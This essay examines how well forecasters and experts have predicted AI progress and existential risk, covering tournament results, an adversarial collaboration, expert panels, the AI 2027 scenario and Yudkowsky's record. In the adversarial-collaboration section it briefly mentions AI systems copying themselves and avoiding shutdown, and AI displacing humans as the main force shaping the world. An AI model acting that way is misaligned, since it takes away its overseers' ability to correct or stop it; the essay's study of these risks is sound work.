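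Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. As evidence, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But unbiased people who expect AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would show the same pattern.

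Some participants blamed the format. They had argued in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The sample of experts was also small and unusual. Only 29 AI experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, and 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction are more open to strange ideas than their colleagues. The 3% estimate may therefore be higher than a typical AI researcher's, although the medians in the AI Impacts surveys were at least as high.

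The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for the long-range questions. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave extinction a median probability of 0.24%, compared with 3% for the AI experts as a whole. This is weak evidence that better forecasters worry less. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together. A person can also score well by knowing which mistakes the other participants share.

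### What had happened by 2025

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four concerned AI systems' performance on tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
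|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which would almost justify disregarding the superforecasters on AI.

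But multiplying them counts much the same evidence four times. AI systems improved quickly on all four tests, so anyone who expected rapid progress in 2022 would have done well on every row. If the four results amount to one observation, the typical ratio of about 2.8 measures how much they favour the experts better than the product does. The right figure is probably somewhat higher, since the tests differ.

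The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These were not the experts who forecast AI, but specialists may tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study. If so, some of the AI experts' lead came from optimism that happened to be right.

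Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on the AI tests.

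The institute also checked whether people who did better on the short-term questions were more or less worried about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the scores are no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried forecasters more. But few of the questions were about AI, and how accurately someone forecasts the price of hydrogen may have little to do with how well they understand AI risk.

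### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, before publishing the tournament's results, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. They included 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how, over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

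The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of the change had other causes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

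Neither misunderstanding nor disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive seems to explain the gap. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and both thought that AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

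The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, and they doubted that long theoretical arguments help much with forecasting. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and trusted such arguments more. This resembles the contrast between past cases and causal models, but the concerned group was using a reference class too. The two sides' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

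The participants hoped that events before 2030 would narrow the gap, but expected them to narrow it only slightly. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could, for example, copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Its example of a fairly informative question for a sceptic was one that would move someone from 1% to 3.4% if the answer were yes and to 0.4% if it were no, which would still leave them far from the concerned group.

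Another informative crux for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thought this was mainly because people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group may be slow to respond to evidence that each member has already seen.

### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

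In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score by any AI system on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score the median expert had expected by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

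A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means solving five. Earlier systems had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. Luck could account for some of the jump. A system able to solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and companies release many systems. The possibility of luck weakens the evidence from that test, but it can't explain why forecasters erred in the same direction on so many others.

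Experts and superforecasters appear to have underestimated AI progress again in spring 2026, when they expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left.

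By then, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. They expected AI systems to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Over nine months, the superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Their caution in 2022 is not enough reason to discount them without checking their current forecasts.

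### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* also got the pace of progress wrong, but it overestimated it. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Later the figure was nearer 75%. At 65%, something the scenario places two years ahead takes just over three years, and at 75% it takes two years and eight months. The superforecasters' median date for AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, about 13 years after their forecast, but it happened in less than three. That was one of their worst forecasts, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between the groups.

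The grade is also limited because the authors graded their own predictions and had to combine very different kinds into one percentage. Most of what the scenario describes for 2025 continues trends that were visible when they wrote it. Its more distinctive claim, that AI systems will take over AI research and greatly speed it up, concerns later years. A good grade for 2025 therefore supports the authors' reading of the trends more than their model of what happens next.

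The authors have also changed their dates several times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic switched to later dates during 2025, before the moves to earlier dates in 2026.

A forecaster who changes direction isn't necessarily making a mistake. If she can tell which way her next revision will go, she should make it now, so the direction of good revisions should be unpredictable. A forecaster who always revises towards earlier dates has probably been reacting too slowly to new evidence. But large swings are another reason to plan for a range of dates.

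### Yudkowsky's record

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) is the best-known attempt to assess someone who relies on causal arguments. Garfinkel thought readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers. He argued that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. When he was about twenty, for example, Yudkowsky believed nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade or so. Garfinkel also thought it had been unreasonable in the early 2000s to feel sure that AI would advance very suddenly, because the arguments for this still had large gaps.

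Garfinkel had called his examples cherry-picked. He later conceded that he should have explained how he chose them and had not done enough to defend his conclusion about deference. But he still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards drama and overconfidence. He rejected the defence that everyone writes foolish things when young. He argued that few people start an organisation and spend years acting on such a belief, and that the early prediction closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

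One AI researcher replied that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that many people have no embarrassing predictions because they never made a large claim. He said that judging people by their track records favours those who publish their all-things-considered views over those who publish their independent impressions. He thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his ideas very seriously, because few people have produced arguments as important. He doubted that halving one of Yudkowsky's probabilities would change many decisions.

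Another researcher disagreed about the probabilities. If someone is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone, then preventing a pandemic from causing extinction matters in only one case in 10,000, compared with half of all cases if they are 50% sure. A funder choosing between reducing AI risk and preventing pandemics needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

Both replies can be right, because a person can be good at noticing important possibilities and bad at judging how likely they are. Garfinkel's examples are mainly about the second skill. They are weaker evidence than the tournament's results, since the institute chose its questions before anyone knew the answers and asked everyone the same ones. A critic could probably find several bad predictions in twenty years of writing by almost anyone who made many.

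### Errors in the same direction

Yudkowsky and *AI 2027* expected too much too soon, but most recent mistakes about AI have been underestimates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still expected it to be too slow. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, although critics at the time had accused him of believing AI companies' hype. He found that the companies' leaders had mostly been a little too fast, as things they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

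Combining the styles doesn't remove an error they share. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved overall accuracy. But averaging the two groups' probabilities for the four AI results would have given about 17%, which is worse than relying on the experts alone.

AI's record of beating the consensus gives some support for modestly raising forecasts of its benchmark results. It doesn't support a general rule that people underestimate technology, since both groups in the tournament expected far too much of hydrogen and carbon capture. Once forecasters have adjusted for their past errors, anyone who adds the same correction to the new consensus will predict too much progress.

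### From benchmarks to catastrophe

People who expected fast progress on benchmarks may also deserve more trust about catastrophe. The best reason is that the same assumption can shape forecasts of both. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave extinction a low probability partly because they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. If the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated AI progress for the same reason, their errors are evidence against applying that assumption to AI. The superforecasters also thought extinction was more than four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2070.

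However, that adjustment closes little of the gap. If the benchmark results convinced everyone that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters in the follow-up group would move from 0.225% to 1% and the experts from 2% to 6%, which is still six times as high. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides agreed almost exactly about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, yet their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 150. Similarly, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress.

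A good benchmark record should therefore change an estimate of the risk only modestly. A forecaster who starts by weighting the follow-up group's 1% and 6% equally would put the risk at 3.5%, assuming AGI by 2070. Applying the ratio of 2.8 in favour of the experts would raise this to 4.7%, and even the inflated ratio of 65 would raise it only to 5.9%. The change should be smaller still because the benchmark record doesn't cover containing accidents. Any estimate above 6%, such as 20% or 90%, needs other evidence, because the experts who earned that record didn't go higher than 6%.

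Better evidence would come from scoring people on questions closer to what they disagree about. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on existential risk is slow and that there are few good short-term substitutes for the outcomes that matter. The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun to ask about some possible substitutes. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey on smaller disasters that AI might cause, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Forecasters who do well on those questions will have shown some skill at judging how AI does harm and how governments respond, which they could not show by predicting test scores.
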